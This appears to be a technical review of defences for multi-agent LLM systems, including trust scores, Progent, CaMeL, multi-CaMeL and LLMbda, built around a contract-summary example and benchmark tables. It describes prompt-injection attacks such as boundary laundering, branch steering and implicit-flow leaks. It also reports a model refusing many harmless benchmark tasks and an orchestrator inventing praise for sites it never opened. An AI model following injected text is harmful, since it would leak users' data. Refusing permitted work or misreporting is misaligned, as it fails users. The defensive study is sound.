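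In the contract job, the outside address appears only in the contract, so AgentCap does not issue a token for mail to it. The legal department's address comes from the company directory, which the operator can mark as trusted, so mail to it goes through. No one has to list the recipients for each task in advance. The clause could still cause the orchestrator to send the summary to the wrong colleague, because that colleague's address is in the directory too.

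A value that appears in both kinds of source passes AgentCap's check. *SPILLWAY* (2026) is stricter. It collects identities from typed fields that read-only tools return, such as the sender field of an email, and initially refuses a target that also occurs in untrusted free text. A judge can then reopen some refusals. This should make it harder for an attacker to choose among known recipients by naming one in a document, but it should also cause more refusals when a legitimate document mentions the right person.

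AgentCap's token does not record the argument values. The wrapper requests a token for each call, so normally the values it checks should be the values the tool receives. But a worker with a delegated token supplies its own arguments, and the paper's list of checks on delegated tokens does not mention where those arguments come from. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which describes a similar monitor, closes this kind of gap for user confirmations by tying each one to a hash of the complete call, so changing any argument invalidates the confirmation.

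### How the score falls and recovers

AgentCap starts each agent at t = 0.8. After an anomaly, the score becomes t(1 − d), with decay rate d = 0.3. After a normal outcome, it becomes t + r(1 − t), with recovery rate r = 0.01. Three anomalies in a row give

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.560
0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392
0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274

The agent loses write authority after the second anomaly and is sandboxed after the third.

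Recovery is much slower. Each normal outcome reduces the distance between the score and 1 by 1%. At 0.392 that distance is 0.608, and it must fall to 0.2 for the score to return to 0.8. This takes 111 normal outcomes, the smallest n for which 0.608 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2. The sample policy requires 0.8 for sending money, so a single anomaly stops a new agent from making payments until it has had 79 normal outcomes.

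A refusal by the gate counts as an anomaly, so an attacker can disable an honest agent by provoking refusals. If the clause in the contract leads the orchestrator to try to message the outside address three times, AgentCap blocks all three messages and then sandboxes the orchestrator. The contract stays inside the firm, but the user doesn't get her summary. A sandboxed agent receives no tokens, so it cannot recover through normal calls.

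The researchers varied the starting score, the two rates and the two revocation thresholds one at a time, in 23 settings. Agents were sandboxed after one to ten anomalies, depending on the setting, and the one legitimate request in each trial went through. The counts follow directly from the decay formula, so the sweep confirms that the code does the arithmetic correctly but doesn't measure how often honest agents would lose authority in ordinary work.

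### Results on injection benchmarks

AgentDojo and InjecAgent are collections of agent tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. The researchers ran 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, with and without AgentCap. Utility is the percentage of user tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Loss of utility without attacks (points) |
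|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0.00 | 75.68 → 75.04 | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 62.24 | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0.00 | 72.96 → 65.37 | 5.9 |

The reductions are large, but the zeros are partly due to GPT-5.4's own resistance. With GPT-4o, some attacks succeeded because the policy had not marked an argument as sensitive or a field as untrusted. The same gaps were there when GPT-5.4 ran, but no attack got through them. Other attacks succeeded by asking only for a textual answer, which a gate on tools cannot stop.

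Each condition was run only once, so the results don't show how much the figures would vary between runs. The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before testing. This procedure is fair, but in practice an operator would have to write policies for tasks nobody has described yet.

The attacks were also fixed in advance. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) does not treat a low success rate on such attacks as evidence of robustness. It cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who broke eight defences with attacks tailored to them, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each. Nobody has reported a comparable test of AgentCap.

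Delegation got much less testing. In small controlled scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a delegated token or reuse one in an unrelated session. Like DelegateGuard's benchmark, this mainly confirms that the code enforces its own rules. None of the scenarios isolates the trust score either, so we cannot tell whether it contributed to the benchmark results, which may well be due mostly to the provenance check.

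### Progent: growth only by approval

The researchers also compared AgentCap with Progent, which handles changes in authority without a score. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. A call that matches no rule fails. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a new one as tool results arrive.

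Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied) checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P). If so, the new policy takes effect automatically. If not, it is an expansion and needs approval. In the contract job, a policy that limits mail to the legal department once its address is known would take effect automatically. If the clause led the model to add the outside address, the solver would classify the change as an expansion, regardless of any justification in the clause.

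With GPT-4o, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The approver accepted every expansion in these runs, so the figures measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies and do not test the guarantee. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the initial policy stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that the reviewers' workload could be manageable.

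*AgentCap* compares its system with Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks without attacks and 74.88% under attack, while Progent completed 68.04% and 59.64%. AgentCap also let fewer attacks succeed. Progent often blocked legitimate calls because the generated policy did not allow for their arguments. But people who had seen the task descriptions wrote AgentCap's policies, while Progent generated its policies during the run, so the comparison tests the source of the policies as much as the mechanisms. The comparison also restores two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues had excluded because the attacks only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

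Progent is less informative about handoffs because its multi-agent test applied one policy to a coordinator and six sub-agents. The policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but a shared policy cannot keep a sub-agent from using a tool that only the coordinator needs. Shi and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own policy where permissions differ, but they did not test this.

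### How Trust-Gated Capability Control computes a grant

Trust-Gated Capability Control keeps five scores per agent, one for each "layer": epistemic reliability, behavioural alignment, role awareness, social accountability and institutional governance. The system checks each layer repeatedly and keeps running counts of passes, a, and failures, b. At every step, it multiplies both counts by a factor γ, slightly below 1, so that old evidence fades. It then adds 1 to a for a pass or ω to b for a failure. The layer's score is T = a/(a + b).

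With ω = 3, failures count three times as much as passes. If an agent passes a fraction ρ of its checks, its score settles near ρ/(ρ + 3(1 − ρ)). A 90% pass rate gives a score of 0.75, and a 30% pass rate gives about 0.13.

A weak layer also lowers the layers that depend on it. The effective score of layer i is

Eᵢ = Tᵢ × ∏ (1 − Cᵢₖ(1 − Tₖ))

where the product runs over the layers k below i, and Cᵢₖ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly layer i depends on layer k. The composite score is

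Φ = (Σ αᵢ Eᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

with weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and a negative p. The system shifts the weights towards layers that have recently caused harm. A negative p keeps the result close to the weakest layer. If one effective score is 0.13, the other four are 0.75, the weights are equal and p is −6, the composite is about 0.17, whereas the ordinary average is 0.63.

The agent receives capability c if and only if

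Φ ≥ θ_c and Eᵢ ≥ θ_c,ᵢ for every layer i that c requires.

The deployer sets these thresholds. A mail tool, for example, might require both a high epistemic score and a high composite score. The system re-evaluates the rule at every step and revokes the capability as soon as any part of the rule fails.

The paper's main theorem concerns a "sleeper" agent that stays agreeable while its epistemic reliability collapses. A gate that uses only the behavioural score would let it keep its capabilities. If every other layer depends on the epistemic one and the epistemic score falls to δ, then Φ is at most δ times a constant that depends on p and the smallest weight. Any capability whose threshold is above this bound is revoked, however agreeable the agent is. The proof is sound, but it assumes that some check detects the collapse. The theorem also doesn't cover an orchestrator that sends the contract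 outside because of one clause, since that orchestrator may be as accurate and well calibrated as ever.

The experiment used random numbers to simulate one agent over 400 repetitions. It involved no language model, messages or secrets. After 80 steps, the pass rate on epistemic checks dropped from about 90% to 30%, while the behavioural pass rate stayed at 93%. The system revoked a high-risk capability after 3.1 steps on average, with a median of 2. A separate test found no violations of the bounds on Φ in 20,000 random draws, as expected, because the bounds are a standard inequality.

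With the paper's settings (γ = 0.985 and ω = 3), two failed checks in a row lower the epistemic score only from 0.75 to about 0.68. The composite must therefore have been only slightly above its threshold of 0.55 before the quick revocation. An honest agent that fails one check in ten would then probably lose the capability occasionally, but the paper reports no rate of false revocations.

The paper lists among its confirmed results that it "breaks" the paradox. The simulation shows that a collapse in one score overrides a high value in another, but it does not measure whether agents disclose less to peers they trust, which is what Xu and colleagues studied.

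### Can a good record earn authority?

In AgentCap, a rising score cannot add calls or minutes to a token that the engine has already signed. It can let an agent obtain new tokens that it could not obtain before, but only if they meet every other condition, so the score only restricts what the policy would otherwise allow. Within the policy's limits, an agent can regain authority without anyone's approval. For example, an agent that has lost write authority could read an account balance 111 times and then send money again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) favours giving more autonomy to agents with good reputations, but warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

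A related difficulty is that AgentCap gives new agents a score of 0.8, which already meets the threshold for payments. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) updates its score as a weighted average of the old score and recent compliance minus a risk penalty, then corrects for how few interactions it has observed. A similar correction would be a sensible addition to AgentCap.

Trust-Gated Capability Control can widen authority in a stronger sense, because high scores alone can create a grant. If the formatting worker meets the thresholds for the mail tool, it gets the tool, even though formatting doesn't require it and the user never asked for it. A deployer could fix this by also requiring a grant derived from the user's task, so that the scores could only take authority away.

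*SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between trust and authorisation, proposes allowing an action only if its risk is below the system's current trust level. An action's risk is the highest of its ratings for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far its effects could spread. This rule takes the particular action into account, but it would still allow a low-risk action that nobody authorised.

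Trust scores are most useful against an agent that is persistently faulty, such as a worker running on a badly updated model. With a fixed grant, the worker could keep making mistakes up to the limit of its authority, but a score-based system can cut it off after a few failures, before anyone has found the cause. Scores are less useful against prompt injection. The orchestrator may have an excellent record until it opens the contract, and a replacement with a perfect score would read the same clause. On its next job, with a harmless document, the original orchestrator would probably behave well again. A provenance check handles this case better because it treats the address found in the contract as untrusted without lowering the agent's score.

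## Multi-CaMeL: separate channels for instructions and data

AgentCap's provenance check stops the orchestrator from mailing an address it found in the contract. But the orchestrator's model has read the hostile clause, which can affect everything it writes afterwards, including its instructions to the worker. CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"; Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) keeps such text away from the model that decides what to do, but it is designed for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, and proposes a repair called multi-CaMeL.

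### How CaMeL works

CaMeL has three parts. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text when the program calls it to extract or summarise something. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores each result in a variable. The planning model never receives the contents of these variables.

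For the contract job, the planning model might write:

```
contract = fetch_document("contract")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise in one page", contract)
send_mail(to="legal department", body=summary)
```

This program exists before any model reads the contract, so the clause cannot add a fourth line that mails the full text elsewhere, though it may cause the quarantined model to write a misleading summary.

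An attacker can still corrupt a value that a legitimate line of code uses. If the user asks for the summary to go "to whoever drafted clause 9", the program has to take the recipient from the contract, where an attacker can insert a false one. The interpreter therefore tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. For example, a policy can refuse a password change unless the new password came from the user.

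Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags "capabilities", which they define as "tags assigned to each individual value that describe control and data-flow relationships" (quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026). That makes them much closer to Denning's labels than to the capabilities of Dennis and Van Horn. A capability in the older sense belongs to an agent and entitles it to use a resource, whereas a CaMeL tag is attached to a piece of data and grants no permissions. An agent that loses a capability can do less, but a value that loses its tags may be allowed to go to more places, because the policy can no longer take its origin into account.

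### Three secure agents in an insecure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a system as M = (A, H, T), where A is a set of agents, H is a tree that shows which agent may call which, and T is a set of tools. The user talks only to the agent at the root. Every other agent has one parent, which calls it like a tool. The called agent treats its parent's message as its user's request.

A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that specifies which tools run and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent or system has control-flow integrity if it follows only plans determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. It is "CaMeL-secure" under a policy S if it also enforces S on every tool call. A single CaMeL agent has control-flow integrity because its planning model reads only trusted text.

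The counterexample has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that can send both email and Slack messages. All three run CaMeL on GPT-5.2, with no policies. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contains an injected instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

1. The database agent's program runs one query and returns the records. Its planning model doesn't see them, so the program is the same with or without the injection.
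2. The orchestrator's program stores the records in a variable and has the quarantined model summarise them. Again, the injection doesn't change the program.
3. The orchestrator's program joins the summary to a sentence telling the notification agent to send it to Julie, and passes on the combined text.
4. The notification agent's planning model reads all of that text as its user's request. It writes a program that sends the Slack message and also emails the outside address.

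Each agent followed a plan based on what it took to be its user's instruction. The summary was data for the orchestrator, but it became part of an instruction for the notification agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

A policy on the email tool might not have helped. In the published programs, the notification agent's planning model copied the applicants' details and the outside address into its program as literal text. CaMeL treats such text as coming from the user, so a rule requiring recipients to come from a trusted source would probably have allowed the email.

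Individual CaMeL blocks attacks that need to change the plan of an agent that receives the injection only as data. One example is OMNI-Leak, an attack by Naik and colleagues that targets employees' social security numbers. Its injection sits in the department-name field of a public table and must make the database agent run an extra query on a private table. Under CaMeL, that agent's planning model never reads the department name, so the injection cannot make it add the query.

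Peters-Gill and colleagues ran this attack five times against CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2, and it never succeeded. Five trials are very weak evidence, because an attack that works in one run out of ten would fail five times in a row more often than not. The structural argument is much stronger evidence, but it also implies a limit to the protection. An attacker who wants only the data that the user's request fetches does not need the extra query and can use boundary laundering instead.

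### When security composes

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this failure is hard to avoid. Under an "expressivity assumption", any system of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has it.

The assumption has two parts. First, for any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call it and return the result. Second, for any two of its tools, which may be the same, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result. Child agents count as tools here.

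For the proof, suppose agent *a* has the untrusted tool. If *a* has a child, some instruction makes agent *a* call the tool and include the result in its message to the child, so the child's plan depends on untrusted data. If *a* has no child, it has a parent, which can ask *a* for the tool's result and then call *a* again with a message that contains it.

The theorem establishes that at least one instruction breaks the system, but not how often ordinary requests do. An operator who accepts only a fixed list of requests could check that none of them involves building a message from tool results.

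The assumption is mild, because an agent that writes programs can easily join two strings, but it does not cover a more important step in the proof. The assumption is that a call's *arguments* depend on untrusted data, while the proof needs the child's *instruction*, and then its plan, to depend on that data. Suppose the formatting worker accepts only a document number and one of three layouts. The orchestrator could take both values from an untrusted tool, which satisfies the assumption as written, but the worker would have no text to mistake for an instruction. An attacker who controls a tool that returns only a page count can change a number in the worker's instruction, but this is unlikely to make the worker send mail.

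I therefore read the theorem as applying when tools return free text and agents accept it as instructions, as they do in most current systems. Multi-CaMeL works by stopping agents from accepting that text as instructions.

### Two channels between agents

In multi-CaMeL, a call to another agent has two arguments. The child's planning model reads the first, called `message`. The second, `variables`, holds named values whose contents the planning model does not see. The child's program can fetch these values while it runs and pass them to tools or to the quarantined model. In the contract job, the orchestrator's program might contain:

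```
formatter(
  message="Lay out the page in the house style and save it.",
  variables={"page": summary, "style": style_guide})
```

The worker's planning model reads the same sentence whatever the contract says.

The interpreter enforces two rules. The first is that the message must not depend on any tool's output. The orchestrator's model is instructed to put such values in `variables`, but security does not depend on the model following that instruction, because the interpreter tracks what went into each string. The rule also applies to trusted tools, so even an address from the company directory must be passed as a variable.

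The second rule is that values keep their tags when they cross between agents. If only the user and the legal department may read the contract, the page reaches the worker with the same restriction, and a policy on the worker's mail tool can enforce it. In DelegateGuard's adaptive tests, an agent could escape the label check by declaring no labels. In Multi-CaMeL the interpreter carries the tags, so an agent cannot leave them out.

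Variable names need protection too. In one published run, the Slack agent's program fetches "user_email" although the message never mentions that name, so the planning model evidently receives the variable names. The stated rule covers only the message, so if a program built a variable name from retrieved text, an attacker could use that name to pass text to the planning model.

To show that the whole system has control-flow integrity, Peters-Gill and colleagues start with the root agent's program and replace each call to a child with the child's own program, continuing down the tree. No message depends on tool output, so trusted information determines the entire expanded program. The argument assumes that the interpreter catches every dependency, which they concede the current one does not, and it covers only trees. Agents that share a memory, message one another as peers or keep their history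 between calls would need further rules. For example, if the worker's planning model read the shared notes directly, text from the contract could reach it.

Untrusted data can still determine which of a plan's branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. In its example, an agent's plan allows for closing a cookie notice, and the agent clicks a malicious advertisement disguised as one. In the contract job, if the program sends leases to one worker and loans to another, whoever drafted the contract may be able to choose which worker receives it.

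CaMeL also trusts the user's request completely, so if the user pastes the contract into her request, the planning model reads the clause as her instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) criticises this assumption and adds that an injected instruction can survive in a summary and mislead its reader. The paper suggests screening requests and checking outputs with models, but an attacker can try to fool those models too.

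### What the benchmarks measured

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 35 injected goals. Peters-Gill and colleagues made MultiAgentDojo by dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration, and separately measured how many tasks each system completed without attacks. They measured only utility on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and left out 29 of its 141 tasks because the necessary data did not exist.

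Each cell below gives the percentage with no CaMeL, with individual CaMeL and with multi-CaMeL, in that order.

| Model | Successful attacks, MultiAgentDojo | Tasks completed, MultiAgentDojo | Tasks completed, AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 69.1 → 53.6 → 52.6 | 88.4 → 67.0 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 86.6 → 73.2 → 66.0 | 87.5 → 82.1 → 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 → 0.5 → 0.0 | 78.4 → 38.1 → 24.7 | 81.2 → 64.3 → 48.2 |
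| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 → 0.4 → 0.0 | 76.3 → 42.3 → 26.8 | 75.9 → 55.4 → 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 27.8 → 13.4 → 7.2 | 64.3 → 20.5 → 26.8 |

Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with individual CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two is nine attacks out of 4,745, all on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine were boundary laundering, the problem multi-CaMeL is meant to fix. But AgentDojo's injections were not written to travel through one agent and take over the next, and an attacker who aimed for that would probably beat individual CaMeL more often. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as evidence of general robustness.

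The multi-CaMeL paper describes the drop in task performance from individual CaMeL to multi-CaMeL as modest. The drop averages 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench and 8.7 points on MultiAgentDojo. On MultiAgentDojo, this adds to the drop individual CaMeL already causes, and GPT-4.1 completes less than a third of the tasks it could do without protection. The paper also notes that the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap for every model on AssetOpsBench, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. GPT-4.1 falls by 16.1 points on that benchmark, and a standard test that treats the runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01.

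Stronger models seem to lose less performance under multi-CaMeL, but ability doesn't fully explain the difference. Without multi-CaMeL, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on AssetOpsBench. With it, Fable 5's score falls by 20.5 points and GPT-5.5's by 8.0. On MultiAgentDojo, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark's style. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

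Most failures happened because the program could not adapt to what it found. Sometimes an agent could not get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones instead, and the parent's program continued anyway.

In one published run, it is doubtful whether the result should count as a success. The user asked the system to visit two people's websites and send each person feedback. Under multi-CaMeL, the Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator wrote the feedback into its program before any agent had opened either site. It praised one site for its "clean design", although the page contained only a line of introduction, an email address and the injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this run as blocking the attack and completing the task. The program also took the email address from one of the websites and invited that address to the Slack workspace, so whoever controlled the page could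 choose who was invited. Channel separation permits this, because the address is data. A policy on the invitation tool could prevent it, but these tests used no policies.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to a rule such as "get approval from legal before sending, and file a copy afterwards". CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the planning model's whole program before any tool runs.

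It converts the program into a finite-state machine whose states are points in the program, and marks each state with the tool it calls and whether the arguments come from trusted sources. It then checks rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For the contract job, the rules might be:

- AG(send → recipient trusted): on every path, whenever the program sends mail, the recipient comes from a trusted source.
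- A[¬send U approved]: on every path, the program sends nothing until it has asked for approval, and it does ask.
- AF(file copy): every path eventually files a copy.

If a rule fails, a model checker produces a path that breaks it, and the planning model uses that path to repair the program.

The third rule is a liveness property, meaning that something must eventually happen. Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch and halt a program cannot enforce such a property. CaMeLoT can check it because it has the whole program in advance. However, it proves only that every path contains the call to file a copy, and the call could still fail when it runs.

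CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. After excluding 22 tasks in which the program did not do what the user wanted, the two systems agreed on 59 of the remaining 75. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL relied on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a file. In a test with seven unsafe programs for handling security alerts, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules for this test to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result mainly confirms that the checker works.

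The checker ignores the conditions on branches and loops and assumes that any path could happen, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also treats each tool as a black box. If the tool is another agent, CaMeLoT checks the orchestrator's call to the worker but not the worker's program. Multi-CaMeL might make it possible to check the worker's program too, because its messages do not depend on tool results. The system could in principle generate the workers' programs first and then check the expanded plan, though neither paper tries this.

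### When a worker needs instructions from a document

Some retrieved text contains instructions that the agent should follow. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a page that asks the user to enter a code sent to her inbox, and treats ignoring all such instructions as a failure. The house style guide in the contract job also contains instructions that the agent should follow.

Multi-CaMeL can handle the guide as long as the guide only affects text. The worker's program passes the page and the guide to the quarantined model, which rewrites the page. But suppose the guide includes an instruction to attach the current disclaimer from the legal folder. The worker's planning model writes the program without the guide as input, so the program won't fetch the disclaimer unless the model already included that step.

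Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. MultiAgentDojo uses the same 97 tasks, so its figures probably understate how much fixed plans hurt performance on less predictable work. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and contain at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent did. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) observes that designs of this kind have so far worked only with small, well-defined sets of tools.

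One response is to let a model judge which instructions are legitimate. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injection, includes a rule that treats content as harmless if it comes from the source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, Alice's instructions do not count as an injection. The rule helps with the style guide, but the user also names the contract in the contract job, so the rule alone would let the hostile clause through.

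*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents another option, an agent called Prudentia that keeps untrusted text in variables but can ask the user to endorse a variable before its planning model reads it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES, the system it builds on. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many human interventions as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

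Those tests assume that the user always notices an attack. Endorsing text makes an attack harder to notice in one respect, because she has to find the hostile item before seeing what it would make the agent do. If she misses it, the agent can act on it without asking again. Approving each action takes longer, but she sees the outside address before the message goes out. She might reasonably endorse a two-page style guide from her own firm, but if she endorsed the whole contract so that the agent could follow one clause, the agent could also follow the drafter's other clauses. Multi-CaMeL's rule on messages has no exception for endorsed text, so an operator who wanted one would have to add it and decide whether text that the user endorsed for the orchestrator may also instruct the worker.

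## LLMbda and capability types: guarantees for the program that runs the agents

Multi-CaMeL is only as reliable as the interpreter that tracks what went into each value, and Peters-Gill and colleagues concede that theirs misses some dependencies. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps of this kind in the original CaMeL interpreter. For example, when a program inserts an untrusted value into a string literal, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. Programs often build messages to other agents this way.

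Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language. It is a calculus in the strict sense because every step has a mathematical definition and the security theorems cover every program in the language. A developer can write a whole agent in it, including the loop that calls the model. A second line of work, from EPFL, uses the compiler of an existing language, Scala 3, to check model-written code before it runs.

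### A leak through a branch that never runs

Suppose an agent manages a bank account, and an attacker wants to know whether the balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks the direct route, a line that sends an email if the balance is high, because the decision to send depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues describe an indirect route that CaMeL misses. A program of this kind might be:

```
rich = True
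tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to False and marks it as secret, so the fourth line skips its assignment. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so `rich` stays True and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the fourth line sets `rich` to False and no email goes out. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is high. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974. It arises because a monitor that only tracks a run cannot label an assignment that the program skips.

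CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and no label tracks that loop. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one bit. Most guarantees of this type allow a leak that small in a single run, but a program that adapts between attempts can extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

Hostile text in a document cannot change CaMeL's program, so an attacker would have trouble exploiting either leak. However, the planning model could still accidentally write code that leaks in one of these ways.

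### Conversations as part of the language

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, with four expressions for talking to a model:

| Expression | Effect |
|---|---|
| `send e` | adds the value of `e` to the conversation as a prompt |
| `recv` | samples a response from the model, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code |
| `fork e` | saves the conversation, evaluates `e`, restores the saved conversation and keeps the value of `e` |
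| `clear` | empties the conversation |

The shorthand `@e` sends `e` and then receives the response. It returns a pair whose first element is a flag showing whether the response was valid code and whose second is the value. A response that is plain data, such as a string, evaluates to itself.

Every value carries a label. The simplest setting has two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, which give four labels: {}, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. We write ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, "ℓ₁ may flow to ℓ₂", if ℓ₂ contains every mark in ℓ₁. The conversation also has a label, which covers everything the program has sent to it. The interpreter keeps a program-counter label, pc, which covers whatever influenced the decision to run the current code.

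These rules do most of the work:

1. A program may send to a conversation only if pc ⊑ the conversation's label. The conversation then acquires the marks of the new message.
2. A response runs with pc set to the conversation's label, so everything it produces carries at least that label.
3. `assert ℓ e` stops the run unless the label of `e` may flow to ℓ.

Rule 1 prevents the leak through the untaken branch. Variables in LLMbda never change, so the conversation is the only thing a program can update. Suppose a secret condition decides whether the program sends "Set x = true" to a public conversation. The interpreter stops the run instead of marking the conversation as secret. Marking it wouldn't prevent the leak, because when the condition is false the program sends nothing, the conversation stays public, and the missing message reveals that the condition was false.

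### A forked conversation reads the contract

In LLMbda, the contract job might look like this:

```
let contract = ["U","S"] : fetch "contract" in
let reply = fork (let _ = clear in
                  @("Summarise in one page: " + contract)) in
let page = reply.[1] in
let note = @"Write a one-line cover note for a contract summary." in
send_mail "legal department" note.[1] page
```

1. The first line labels the contract {U, S}. The main conversation is empty and its label is {}.
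2. `fork` saves the main conversation and `clear` empties the working copy. The program sends the prompt, which includes the contract, so the working copy's label becomes {U, S}.
3. The model's response runs with pc = {U, S}, so `reply` and `page` are labelled {U, S}.
4. `fork` restores the main conversation, which has never contained the contract and still has the label {}.
5. The model writes the cover note in the main conversation. The note's label is {}, and the clause cannot have influenced it.
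6. The mail tool can now assert that the recipient and the note are trusted, and check that the recipient may read a secret page.

The clause might cause the model to answer step 3 with code that mails the contract to the outside address. The interpreter would run that code, but with pc = {U, S}, so it would label even a hard-coded address untrusted. A mail tool that asserts a trusted recipient would refuse that address.

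If the program had requested the summary in the main conversation, that conversation's label would have become {U, S}. The cover note would have inherited the label, and the mail tool would have rejected it. CaMeL's architecture separates the planning model from the quarantined model, whereas an LLMbda program must create that separation itself with `fork` and `clear`. A program that doesn't do this is less useful, but the labels are still enforced.

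The labels protect only the arguments that the tools check. In one example from Garby and colleagues, the mail tool asserts that a reminder's subject and body are trusted but does not check the recipient, which a quarantined model extracts from an email. An injected instruction can therefore change who receives the reminder, though not its subject or body.

### What the noninterference theorem says

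Noninterference means that changing protected inputs does not change what an observer can see. An observer at level m sees every value whose label may flow to m. Two starting points are indistinguishable at m, written e₀ ~ₘ e₁, if they differ only in parts the observer cannot see. If m is {S}, the observer sees everything except untrusted values, so two versions of the job that differ only in the contract's text are indistinguishable.

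For an ordinary program, the theorem would guarantee that indistinguishable starts give indistinguishable results. A language model samples its responses, so one start can lead to many results, and the theorem is probabilistic because it compares their probabilities. It is also termination-insensitive, meaning that hidden inputs may affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else that the observer sees. A run stopped by an `assert` counts as unfinished.

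Let ⟦C, e⟧ₘ be the probability of each result, as the observer at m sees it, when expression e starts in conversation C. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run does not finish. Two such distributions μ and ν are compatible, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third distribution ω, also with a total of at most 1, that gives every result at least as much probability as μ and ν do. The theorem states that for every program without endorsement and every level m,

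C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ ⟹ ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

where both runs start with the same pc.

For example, suppose a program picks a department to write to, and the choice carries a trusted label. The rows show three versions of the contract:

| | Legal | Finance | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest contract | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hostile clause A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Hostile clause B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

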